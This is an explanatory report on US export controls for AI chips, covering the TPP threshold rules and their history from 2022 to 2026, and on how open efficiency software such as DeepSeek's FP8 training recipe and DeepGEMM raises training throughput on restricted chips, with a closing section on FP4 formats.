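# Open efficiency software and AI chip export controls

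## What US chip controls limit and how a training run uses a chip

Since October 2022, US export controls on AI chips have used licensing rules to limit which processors companies may sell to customers in China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and justifies them by citing the military uses of advanced AI models. The rules cover accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up nearly all the work of training and running an AI model. The American company Nvidia dominates the market with its graphics processors (GPUs). AMD, also American, sells a competing line, and the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend chips, which it calls NPUs.

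The controls restrict hardware, but how much training a developer gets from the chips it already has depends heavily on software, which the controls do much less to limit. Efficiency software is code that gets more useful training or generation out of the same chips. Some of it does arithmetic with shorter numbers, some gives chips other work while they wait for data from each other, some saves memory, and some lets Huawei's or AMD's chips run programs first written for Nvidia's. Efficiency software matters most to restricted labs, the developers (mostly Chinese) that export controls prevent from freely buying the best accelerators.

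Code counts as openly published when anyone can download it under a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that lets them run, change and resell it with few conditions. Someone working from a paper's description of a method has to write the program, debug it and tune it to a particular chip, which can take skilled engineers months for low-level code. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, has published both papers and code. Its December 2024 report on the V3 model described a whole training system, but the code it released two months later covered only parts of that system. Open model weights differ from both because a developer can run and retrain the model without seeing the code that produced it.

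### One training step

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The developer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model in many thousands of steps, each using a batch of several million tokens.

Each step begins with the forward pass. The chips turn every token into a list of numbers and multiply that list by the weight matrices of one layer after another. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The chips then compare those probabilities with the actual next token to calculate the loss, a measure of error.

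In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and calculate the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. One gives the gradient for the layer's weights, and the other gives the error signal for the layer below. In the weight update that follows, a procedure called the optimiser moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, usually scaling the move by running averages of earlier gradients and their squares.

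The arithmetic is easy to estimate. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, which makes two operations, and in four more in the backward pass. So for a model with N weights and a training text of D tokens,

total operations ≈ 6 × N × D.

An accelerator's peak arithmetic rate determines the minimum time it needs to do the arithmetic in a training run. This rate is measured in trillions of operations per second, called teraflops when the numbers are floating-point.

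Training also needs enough memory, and that memory has to be fast. In a common recipe, each weight takes up 16 bytes during training: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy and eight for the optimiser's two averages. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, so with that recipe it would need about 10.7 terabytes before counting any intermediate results, which is more than 130 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100s can hold. Speed matters because a processor does no arithmetic while it waits for data. Accelerators keep their working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. An H100 can do roughly 295 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. Large matrix multiplications reuse each byte often enough to keep the processor busy, but many smaller operations do not, and nor does generating text one token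 at a time.

No single chip can hold or train such a model, so the chips must also exchange data over an interconnect. If each chip processes its own share of the batch, the chips must average their gradients before the update. If the developer splits a layer across several chips, those chips must exchange partial results during each pass. Links within a server are much faster than links between servers. Nvidia's NVLink, which connects the GPUs in a server, carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction on an H100, while a typical network port between servers carries about 50.

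How long a training step takes depends on how much the software overlaps the use of these three resources. The time ranges from that of the slowest resource, with perfect overlap, to the sum of all three, with no overlap. Much efficiency software shortens the step by increasing the overlap.

### Experts, kernels and utilisation

Most large open models of the past two years are mixtures of experts (MoE). In these models, a layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so N in the formula above is 37 billion, and V3 needs about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model the same size that uses every weight.

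The MoE design reduces arithmetic but puts more demand on memory and on the links between chips. All 671 billion weights must still be in memory, so developers put different experts on different chips, an arrangement called expert parallelism. Each token then has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back, in every MoE layer and in both the forward and backward passes. This is a poor fit for a lab whose chips have plenty of arithmetic capacity but slow links, unless its software can overlap the communication with computation.

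Kernels are the software that works most directly with the chip. Each is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The programmer decides how to split the matrices into tiles that fit in the small, very fast memory inside the processor, what order to fetch the tiles in, and what to compute while the next one loads. Two kernels that give the same answer on the same chip can differ several-fold in speed. Nvidia's lead rests partly on a large stock of well-tuned kernels for CUDA, its programming layer. Huawei's counterpart is CANN, and kernels written for one do not run on the other.

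Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves, and it depends on which peak is used. V3's final training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2,788,000 hours of GPU time on Nvidia H800s. *DeepSeek*, Greg Allen's testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, cites the lab's own report for the number of hours. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 327 trillion per second for each chip over those hours. The H800's peak with 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion, so utilisation was about a third. But V3 did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and measured against that peak, utilisation was about a sixth. The estimate leaves out the attention mechanism, by which each token draws on earlier ones, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

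Either way, most of the chip's nominal capacity went unused. This is normal for large runs, and it is why software can matter so much. Raising utilisation from 33 to 40 per cent gives a lab the same benefit as buying a fifth more chips. Effective compute measures such gains as the computing power a lab would have needed to produce the same model without the improvement.

The chip-hours used to train V3 became famous because they come to $5.6 million at an assumed two dollars each. Allen points out that this figure covers only the final run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments. A lab restricted by export controls needs chips for those experiments too.

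### Total processing performance

To decide which chips need a licence, the US rules use a single number for arithmetic, total processing performance (TPP). The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Datasheets customarily count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the formula includes a factor of two, and twice MacTOPS is the rate on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers. If a chip supports several number formats, the rule uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Datasheets often list rates for "sparse" matrices, in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a fixed pattern. The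 rule uses the dense rate, which is normally half as high on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's dense figures for the H100 are 989 teraflops in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 in FP8, an 8-bit one. The sums are:

- H100 in 16 bits: 989 × 16 = 15,824. In 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
- H800: the same, because its arithmetic units are the same.
- H20, a chip that Nvidia cut down for China: 148 × 16 = 2,368 in 16 bits, and 296 × 8 = 2,368 in 8.

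A chip's TPP changes little with precision. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers and take up less room in memory and on the wires, so designers usually get about twice the operations per second each time they halve the bit length. TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length, which cancels the gain. This is a reasonable way to rate hardware, since a limit on raw operations per second would mean something different for every number format.

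A lab that trains in BF16 on an H800 has at most 989 trillion operations per second. If its programmers find a way to train the same model in FP8 without harming it, the limit rises to 1,979 trillion, while the chip's TPP stays the same. Rewriting the formula would not help much. BIS could rate chips by their fastest format, but the rating would still describe the chip on the day of sale, and whether a large model trains well in that format depends on algorithms that the buyer may write or download years later.

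Chips are usually designed so that halving the bit length doubles the processing rate, which leaves TPP unchanged, but they don't have to be. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips have a 4-bit rate about three times their 8-bit rate, so their TPP is about 50% higher when calculated at 4 bits than at 8 bits.

### The main chips compared

The figures below are the makers' own peak rates for dense matrices. Interconnect figures cover the fast links between accelerators and add both directions together. The Ascend 950PR figures are the specifications Huawei announced in September 2025.

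| Chip | 16-bit rate (teraflops) | 8-bit rate (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 400 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 (integers only) | 12,032 | 784 | 128 | 3.2 |
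| Huawei Ascend 950PR | not announced | 1,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 2,615 | 20,920 | 896 | 192 | 5.3 |

The H800 has the same arithmetic throughput as the H100 but less than half of its interconnect bandwidth, so code that hides communication delays helps most on the H800. The H20 has the H100's full interconnect bandwidth and more memory, but 15 per cent of its arithmetic throughput. Long training runs on an H20 are therefore slow however well the code is written, though the chip is good at generating text, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

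The Ascend 910C's rated arithmetic speed is three quarters of the H100's, but Allen testified that a shortage of compatible software keeps the utilisation of Ascend chips low. The newer 950PR has a lower TPP than the 910C and half the memory bandwidth, but it has much faster links and supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that the 910C lacks. For a lab with software that can train in FP8, the 950PR may well be more useful despite its lower TPP.

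### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule set two limits, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both. The arithmetic limit, measured as operations multiplied by bits, was equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, and the interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's leading chip then, the A100, reached both limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. According to Allen, US officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip that stayed below one of the limits.

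Nvidia quickly made versions of its chips that were legal to export. It builds spare circuits into its chips so that it can disable defective parts after manufacture by blowing tiny fuses. It used the same mechanism to slow the links on finished A100s to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 is an H100 modified in the same way, and both chips kept their original arithmetic speed. Former members of the government told Allen that officials knew by December 2022 that the policy was not working as intended, but the government did not correct it until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year before the correction. That total includes other products, and nobody has published how many A800s and H800s were in it.

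The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect limit and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which stopped the A800 and the H800. BIS also states the threshold as 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16. The rule added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop customers from getting round the limit by combining many small but advanced chips. A lower tier of the control begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are not controlled if their TPP is below 4,800.

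Nvidia answered with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points under the lower tier, and spread over 814 square millimetres that gives a density of 2.9. With no interconnect limit left to respect, Nvidia could restore the links to full speed, and the rule set no limit on memory bandwidth either. (A separate control, from December 2024, covers HBM sold as a component.)

The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025. Three months later it assured Nvidia that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October, Donald Trump said they had discussed American chips but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according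 to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

This was a far larger concession than the H20. An H200 has almost seven times the TPP of an H20 and more than three times the 2023 threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalized the change in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case when the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is just above that of AMD's MI325X, which has the same arithmetic rate as the MI300X in the table. The presumption of denial remains for Blackwell chips, which exceed both limits. A B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per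 second.

The case-by-case route has several conditions, none of which concerns software. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that production for China will not take up factory capacity that the United States needs for similar or better chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that nobody on a prohibited list gets remote access to the chips.

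A Chinese company needs the licence even if it takes delivery outside China, because since November 2023 the requirement has depended on where the buyer is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May. The controls did not restrict renting in this way until November 2026, when BIS issued a rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to such companies.

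### What Chinese firms may buy in December 2026

Under US law, a Chinese firm may buy an H200, or a chip of similar or lower performance, if the exporter obtains a licence. Exporters have no realistic prospect of a licence to sell Blackwell chips to Chinese firms. The US government has approved ten buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance.

In AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, describes H200 exports to China up to mid-July as "minimal". By then China was restricting the trade more than the US was, because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology and requires its own import approval. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries under that system in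 August. The US was thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to, without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites earlier Reuters reporting that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales, because $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 per chip, and H200s sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia booked most of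 those sales in another period or the count is too high.

Even 10,000 H200s, the smaller figure, would complete V3's final training run in under twelve days if they ran at the speed of DeepSeek's H800s. American labs have far more chips, though, and a company of that size also needs chips to serve its users.

Restricted labs also hold older chips and, in some cases, smuggled ones. Industry sources told Allen that large-scale smuggling of H100s into China was under way by early 2024, and senators were still questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about it on December 3, 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In early 2025 the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 of the older A100s. DeepSeek has acknowledged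 using only H800s for V3. Allen thinks that claim is plausible because so many of the model's design choices make sense only for a lab with limited interconnect. If the estimate is roughly right, H20s made up 60 per cent of DeepSeek's Hopper chips and supplied 18 per cent of their arithmetic capacity.

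## Training in 8-bit arithmetic

The matrix units in Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H800, multiply FP8 numbers twice as fast as BF16 numbers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), describes V3 as the first large open model to use FP8 in training. Nvidia's open library Transformer Engine had supported FP8 training for some time, but most developers kept to BF16 because numbers with so few bits can make training unstable or leave the model slightly worse.

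An FP8 number consists of a sign bit, exponent bits that set its size and fraction bits that set its precision. V3 uses the E4M3 layout, which has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. Its largest value is 448 and its smallest positive value is 1/512. Between 1 and 2 its values are one eighth apart, so rounding can change a number by about 6 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent in BF16. These errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out when a chip adds up thousands of products. Numbers outside the format's range cause more trouble, because the largest are cut to 448 and the smallest become zero.

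### Which operations run in FP8

DeepSeek uses FP8 for all three multiplications that each weight matrix requires, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these formats (FP32 is the ordinary 32-bit format):

| Part of the training step | Format in V3 |
|---|---|
| Multiplications by weight matrices | FP8 inputs, BF16 or FP32 results |
| Attention, normalisation, embedding, output layer, expert routing | BF16 or FP32 |
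| Master copy of the weights, and their gradients | FP32 |
| The optimiser's two running averages | BF16 |
| Intermediate results stored for the backward pass | FP8, or a 12-bit format after attention |
| Data sent to experts on other chips | FP8 |
| Experts' results on the way back | BF16 |

DeepSeek keeps some parts in higher precision because they are sensitive to small errors. A small error in routing, for example, can send a token to the wrong expert. A single update usually changes a weight by far less than the gap between neighbouring FP8 values, so a weight stored only in FP8 would never change. DeepSeek therefore updates the FP32 copy and makes new FP8 weights from it. Other parts, such as normalisation, involve so little arithmetic that FP8 would save very little.

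### One scale per block

Software fits numbers into the range of E4M3 by dividing them by a scale before rounding, then multiplying the result of the calculation by the same scale. The scale is usually the largest absolute value in a group of numbers, divided by 448, so that the largest value just fits. In the simplest recipes, the group is a whole tensor, a complete matrix of weights or intermediate results. According to a later revision of *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), no recipe before V3 used anything finer than one scale per row.

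Suppose a tensor contains one outlier of 448, and the numbers in another part of it are around 0.001. (This gap is wider than usual, to make the effect easy to see.) If the whole tensor shares one scale, that scale is 448 ÷ 448 = 1, and the small numbers have to round to multiples of 1/512, or about 0.00195. If the small numbers have their own block, and the largest is 0.0030, the block's scale is 0.0030 ÷ 448, and they can use the format's whole range.

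| Original number | After rounding, one scale for the tensor | After rounding, one scale for the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0030 | 0.0039 | 0.0030 |
| 0.0012 | 0.0020 | 0.00118 |
| 0.0008 | 0 | 0.00080 |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.00048 |

With the tensor-wide scale, two of the four numbers become zero and the other two are 30 and 63 per cent too large. With the block scale, the largest error is under 4 per cent. Block scaling does not help the numbers in the same block as the outlier, but in DeepSeek's recipe an outlier among the intermediate results shares its block with only 127 other numbers.

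DeepSeek uses one scale for every 128 consecutive numbers from the same token and one for every 128-by-128 block of weights. It calculates each scale from the current values. Some other recipes save time by estimating the scale from earlier steps, but Nvidia's guide to its open training library, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), recommends against this because it reduces precision.

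Small blocks also allowed DeepSeek to use E4M3 everywhere. Earlier recipes used E5M2 in the backward pass, which has one more exponent bit and one fewer fraction bit, because gradients vary so much in size. With a scale for every 128 numbers, the scales account for much of that variation.

### Adding up in 32 bits

Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. When the inputs are FP8, Hopper's matrix units, called tensor cores, keep too few bits of the running total. According to Zhao and colleagues, the tensor core lines up 32 products with the largest of them, keeps 13 fraction bits and cuts off the rest. At that precision, a running total near 4,096 can change only in steps of 0.5, so adding 0.4 to it has no effect. In DeepSeek's test on random matrices, with 4,096 products in each sum, the largest relative error was nearly 2 per cent.

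DeepSeek's solution is to keep the sums inside the tensor core short. After every 128 products, the kernel copies the partial sum to the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units (CUDA cores) and adds it to a total in a 32-bit register. Since 128 is also the length of a block, the kernel can apply the scales at the same moment:

result = sum over blocks of (input scale × weight scale × sum of 128 FP8 products)

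The tensor core calculates the inner sum and the CUDA cores do the rest. An H800 can run two groups of threads at once, so one group multiplies while the other copies. DeepSeek found that 128 elements was the shortest interval that clearly improved precision without slowing the kernel much.

The copying still adds overhead, so Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers to let tensor cores apply the scales directly. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do this, using a format called MXFP8 with one scale for every 32 numbers. Labs that can buy Blackwell chips therefore have hardware that does much of what DeepSeek had to implement in software.

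### Tests against BF16

Training V3 a second time in BF16 would have cost too much, so DeepSeek first compared FP8 with BF16 on two smaller models. One had about 16 billion weights and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion weights and was trained on roughly 0.9 trillion. On both, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with BF16, which DeepSeek considers well within the random variation between runs.

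The backward pass needs some matrices in transposed form, with rows and columns swapped. A square block keeps its shape when transposed, but a block of 128 consecutive numbers in a row becomes a column. DeepSeek therefore tried square blocks for the gradients that pass from layer to layer, but a 16-billion-weight model diverged, meaning that training broke down, in a run of around 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that these gradients differ so much in size between tokens that a block covering 128 tokens brings back the outlier problem.

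V3 has about three times as many weights as the larger test model and trained on 16 times as many tokens, so the tests leave some doubt about whether small errors build up over a full-length run. *To FP8 and Back Again* is sceptical of FP8 training in general. It cites DeepSeek's need for custom kernels as evidence that simpler recipes had not been stable enough to save money, and it calls for checks that new recipes match BF16 outside the usual architectures and settings.

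Nvidia has since made a much longer comparison, described in *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025). It trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than V3 was trained on, and perplexity with MXFP8 stayed within 0.5 per cent of BF16 throughout. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this is a difference of about 0.005 in the loss, the same as DeepSeek's limit of 0.25 per cent at a typical loss of around 2. Nvidia's blocks are four times smaller than DeepSeek's and its model was far smaller than V3, so the experiment does not prove that DeepSeek's exact recipe avoids a slow build-up of errors, but it makes one look unlikely. Nvidia used 3,072 Hopper GPUs, which rounded numbers to MXFP8 and then multiplied them in BF16, so the experiment measured accuracy and not speed.

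### DeepGEMM

Two months after the V3 report, DeepSeek published the matrix multiplication part of its system as *DeepGEMM*, under the MIT licence. (GEMM stands for general matrix multiplication.) The library handles the block scales and the 32-bit totals, both for ordinary layers and for groups of experts. Its central kernel was only about 300 lines long at release. The library compiles its kernels on the user's machine while the program runs, so the compiler can optimise for the exact sizes of the matrices.

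Some of the speed comes from very small adjustments. An H800 has 132 processors, and with the usual 128-by-128 tiles, one of DeepSeek's example matrices uses only 112 of them. Making the tiles 112 wide raises the number of processors in use to 128. DeepSeek's engineers also noticed that a newer version of Nvidia's compiler produced faster code by flipping one bit in a series of instructions. They wrote a script to make similar changes to their own compiled kernels, and some ran over 10 per cent faster. Nvidia's compiler now does this automatically.

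DeepSeek's first published tests on the H800 used matrix shapes from V3. With 4,096 tokens at a time, the kernels for ordinary layers ran at 590 to 1,358 trillion operations per second. With 64 tokens, a size typical of generating text, they ran at 206 to 336 trillion, because reading the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. By April 2025, improvements had raised the top speed to 1,550 trillion, according to the release notes of *DeepGEMM*. That is 78 per cent of the H800's FP8 peak and more than one and a half times its BF16 peak.

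DeepSeek also compared DeepGEMM with its own earlier, carefully tuned kernels. DeepGEMM was up to 2.7 times as fast on small batches, but only 1.0 to 1.2 times as fast at 4,096 tokens, which is closer to the size used in training. It therefore added little speed to DeepSeek's own training and mainly helped labs that lacked kernels of that quality.

Even for them, it was far from a complete training system. The kernels for weight gradients, one of the two backward multiplications, arrived only in May 2025, and users still have to write or find the code that converts numbers to FP8 and transposes them. Because experts receive varying numbers of tokens, the original grouped kernels also required users to pad each expert's batch with empty rows until the number of rows was a multiple of a fixed number. In *TMA-Adaptive FP8 Grouped GEMM*, Su, Fu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial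 Intelligence Laboratory removed the padding and made the operation 1.7 to 20.4 per cent faster on an H800. They also published their code.

### Why training speed does not double

FP8 speeds up only the part of a training step that chips spend on matrix multiplication. If that part takes up a share p of the step in BF16, FP8 makes it r times as fast, and converting numbers adds a share c, then

new step time ÷ old step time = (1 − p) + p/r + c

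Nvidia's Megatron Core benchmarks allow a rough estimate of p. Training V3 in FP8 on 1,024 H100s, the library averaged 368 trillion operations per second per chip. Good FP8 kernels reach about 1,300 trillion while they are multiplying, so multiplication would take up about 28 per cent of the step. In BF16 it would take twice as long, making the whole step 28 per cent longer. That gives a p of about 44 per cent. With r = 2, the new step takes 78 per cent of the old time, a speed gain of 28 per cent. This estimate is generous because it ignores the time conversions take and treats attention as if it ran in FP8.

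In practice r is often below 2. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*, measured FP8 multiplication of square matrices on an H100 at 59 per cent of the peak rate when the matrices were about 4,000 numbers wide, 44 per cent at 2,000 and 11 per cent at 1,000. Mixture-of-experts models lose speed this way because they divide the tokens among many experts, which makes each expert's multiplication small.

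Converting 16-bit numbers to 8-bit ones spends nearly all its time reading and writing memory. A kernel reads the numbers, finds the largest in each block, divides the block by a scale based on that number, rounds the results and writes them back. On Hopper GPUs, the software must also store transposed copies of matrices because the FP8 tensor cores accept only one layout. Each conversion is a small extra kernel that the server's CPU has to launch, and in a model with many experts the GPU can be left waiting for these launches.

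According to *FP8-Flow-MoE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), the data flow in the V3 report requires up to 12 conversions to or from FP8 in one forward and backward pass through an expert layer. In the paper's tests, sending data between chips in FP8 was typically about 1.6 times as fast as in BF16 (less than double, because the scales have to be sent too), but converting before and after the transfer reduced this to about 1.4 times. In the smallest test, FP8 was no faster once conversion was included.

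Leaving everything in FP8 would avoid the conversions, but it runs into the transposition problem. The weight-gradient multiplication needs scales along columns, while the data arrives with scales along rows. The ordinary method converts the numbers back to 16 bits, transposes them, calculates new scales and rounds again, which adds a second rounding error. Wang and colleagues allow only powers of two as scales. Changing from one such scale to another alters a number's exponent bits but not its fraction bits, so there is no second rounding unless the number becomes too small for the format. Their transposition kernel is two to three times as fast as the ordinary method and helps to reduce the 12 conversions to two.

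They then measured training speed with the V3 model on 256 Hopper GPUs. The table gives tokens per second per GPU. To save memory, "recompute all" discards intermediate results and calculates them again in the backward pass, while "recompute some" keeps more of them.

| Setting | Chips sharing a set of experts | BF16 | Ordinary block-scaled FP8 | FP8-Flow-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute all | 8 | 1,109 | 1,146 | 1,176 |
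| Recompute all | 16 | 939 | 938 | 1,012 |
| Recompute all | 32 | 671 | 644 | 779 |
| Recompute some | 8 | 1,178 | 1,178 | 1,193 |
| Recompute some | 16 | 1,055 | 1,031 | 1,111 |
| Recompute some | 32 | out of memory | out of memory | 912 |

Ordinary block-scaled FP8, in the version built into Transformer Engine, ranged from 3 per cent faster to 4 per cent slower than BF16. FP8-Flow-MoE was 6, 8 and 16 per cent faster than BF16 in the first three rows. The paper's headline gain of 21 per cent is measured against ordinary FP8 with 32 chips, where ordinary FP8 was the slowest of the three. A lab would choose the fastest setting for each format, and on that basis the gain over BF16 is only 1 per cent (1,193 against 1,178). However, the tests did not overlap communication with computation, which slows the settings with 16 and 32 chips most. With good overlap, those settings would lose less speed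 and the gain from FP8 could well be larger.

To check accuracy on a smaller scale, Wang and colleagues trained a 16-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens in both formats. The loss curves were almost identical.

### Measured gains in other training systems

Other measurements are more favourable. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts the overall gain from FP8 at about 10 to 25 per cent for large mixture-of-experts models on various chips. Its direct comparisons are on Blackwell. On 256 Nvidia GB200s, training was 22 per cent faster in FP8 than in BF16 for both V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that FP8 cut training time by 7 to 22 per cent for models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and coding tests. It also reports that throughput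 rose by at most 19 per cent, somewhat less than a 22 per cent cut in time would imply.

A gain of 10 to 25 per cent on the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 is equivalent to about 200 to 500 extra chips. That helps a lab that cannot easily buy more, but it is much less than the doubling on the datasheet. The memory savings may matter as much. According to Nvidia's figures, storing intermediate results in FP8 frees about 16 of the 80 gigabytes on each GPU when training V3. A lab can use that memory to recompute less, or to run settings that would not otherwise fit, as in the last row of the table above.

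DeepSeek's recipe has spread quickly. Megatron Core recommends block-scaled FP8 for Hopper chips and lists two Chinese models, MiniMax-M2 and Ant Group's Ling-2.0, among those trained with it. Transformer Engine, an American company's open library, now lets developers use the recipe with a few lines of code, so a restricted lab can adopt it without using DeepSeek's code.

The open version may still be slightly slower than the original. The main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training processed 14.8 trillion tokens in 2,664,000 of the 2,788,000 total GPU-hours, or about 1,540 tokens per second on each H800. More than a year later, in March 2026, Nvidia benchmarked its library training the same model at 1,412 tokens per second on each H100, which has more than twice the H800's bandwidth inside a server.

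### Which chips benefit

All Hopper chips have FP8 units, including the H800, the H20 and the H200, which exporters can now get licenses to sell to China. The same recipe works on all of them with little change. It should help most on the H20, which has enough bandwidth but limited arithmetic speed, so multiplication takes up a much larger share of each step. None of the measurements above used an H20, however.

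The A100 and A800 belong to the generation before Hopper and have no FP8 units. A lab can still use FP8 on them to store data or send it between chips, but it has to convert the numbers back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the arithmetic is no faster. The same is true of Huawei's Ascend 910C.

Both the A100 and the 910C can multiply 8-bit integers quickly, but integers are a poor substitute for FP8 because their values are evenly spaced. With integers, a number rounds to zero if it is more than about 250 times smaller than the largest in its block. In E4M3, an FP8 format, it can be over 400,000 times smaller before that happens. Huawei has added FP8 units to the Ascend 950PR. AMD's MI300 series also has them, but *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports that an untuned FP8 recipe made training steps only 15 per cent faster and left the loss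 worse than in BF16.

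## Training with 4-bit numbers

An FP4 number takes up half the space of an FP8 number, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply FP4 numbers two to three times as fast as FP8 numbers. Software on any chip can pack two FP4 numbers into a byte, which frees memory and reduces the data sent between chips. But the faster arithmetic needs circuits built for FP4, which Hopper chips such as the H800 and H200 lack.

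### MXFP4 and NVFP4

In the usual FP4 layout, called E2M1, a number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. It can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. A 5 rounds to 4 or 6, an error of 20 per cent, and anything between -0.25 and 0.25 becomes zero. Because FP4 has so few values, it needs smaller blocks than the 128-number blocks in DeepSeek's FP8 recipe.

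Two FP4 formats are in common use. MXFP4, an open industry standard, has one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, and the scale must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 has one scale for every 16 numbers and stores it in FP8, which allows values between powers of two. Because FP8 covers a limited range, NVFP4 adds a 32-bit scale for the whole tensor. Including the block scales, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4.5.

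Suppose the largest number in a block is 6.6, so the ideal scale is 6.6 ÷ 6 = 1.1. MXFP4 has to round the scale up to 2. The 6.6 is divided by 2 to give 3.3, rounded to 3 and converted back to 6.0, which is 9 per cent too low. No number in the block uses the values 4 or 6. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.125, which converts the 6.6 back to 6.75, or 2 per cent too high.

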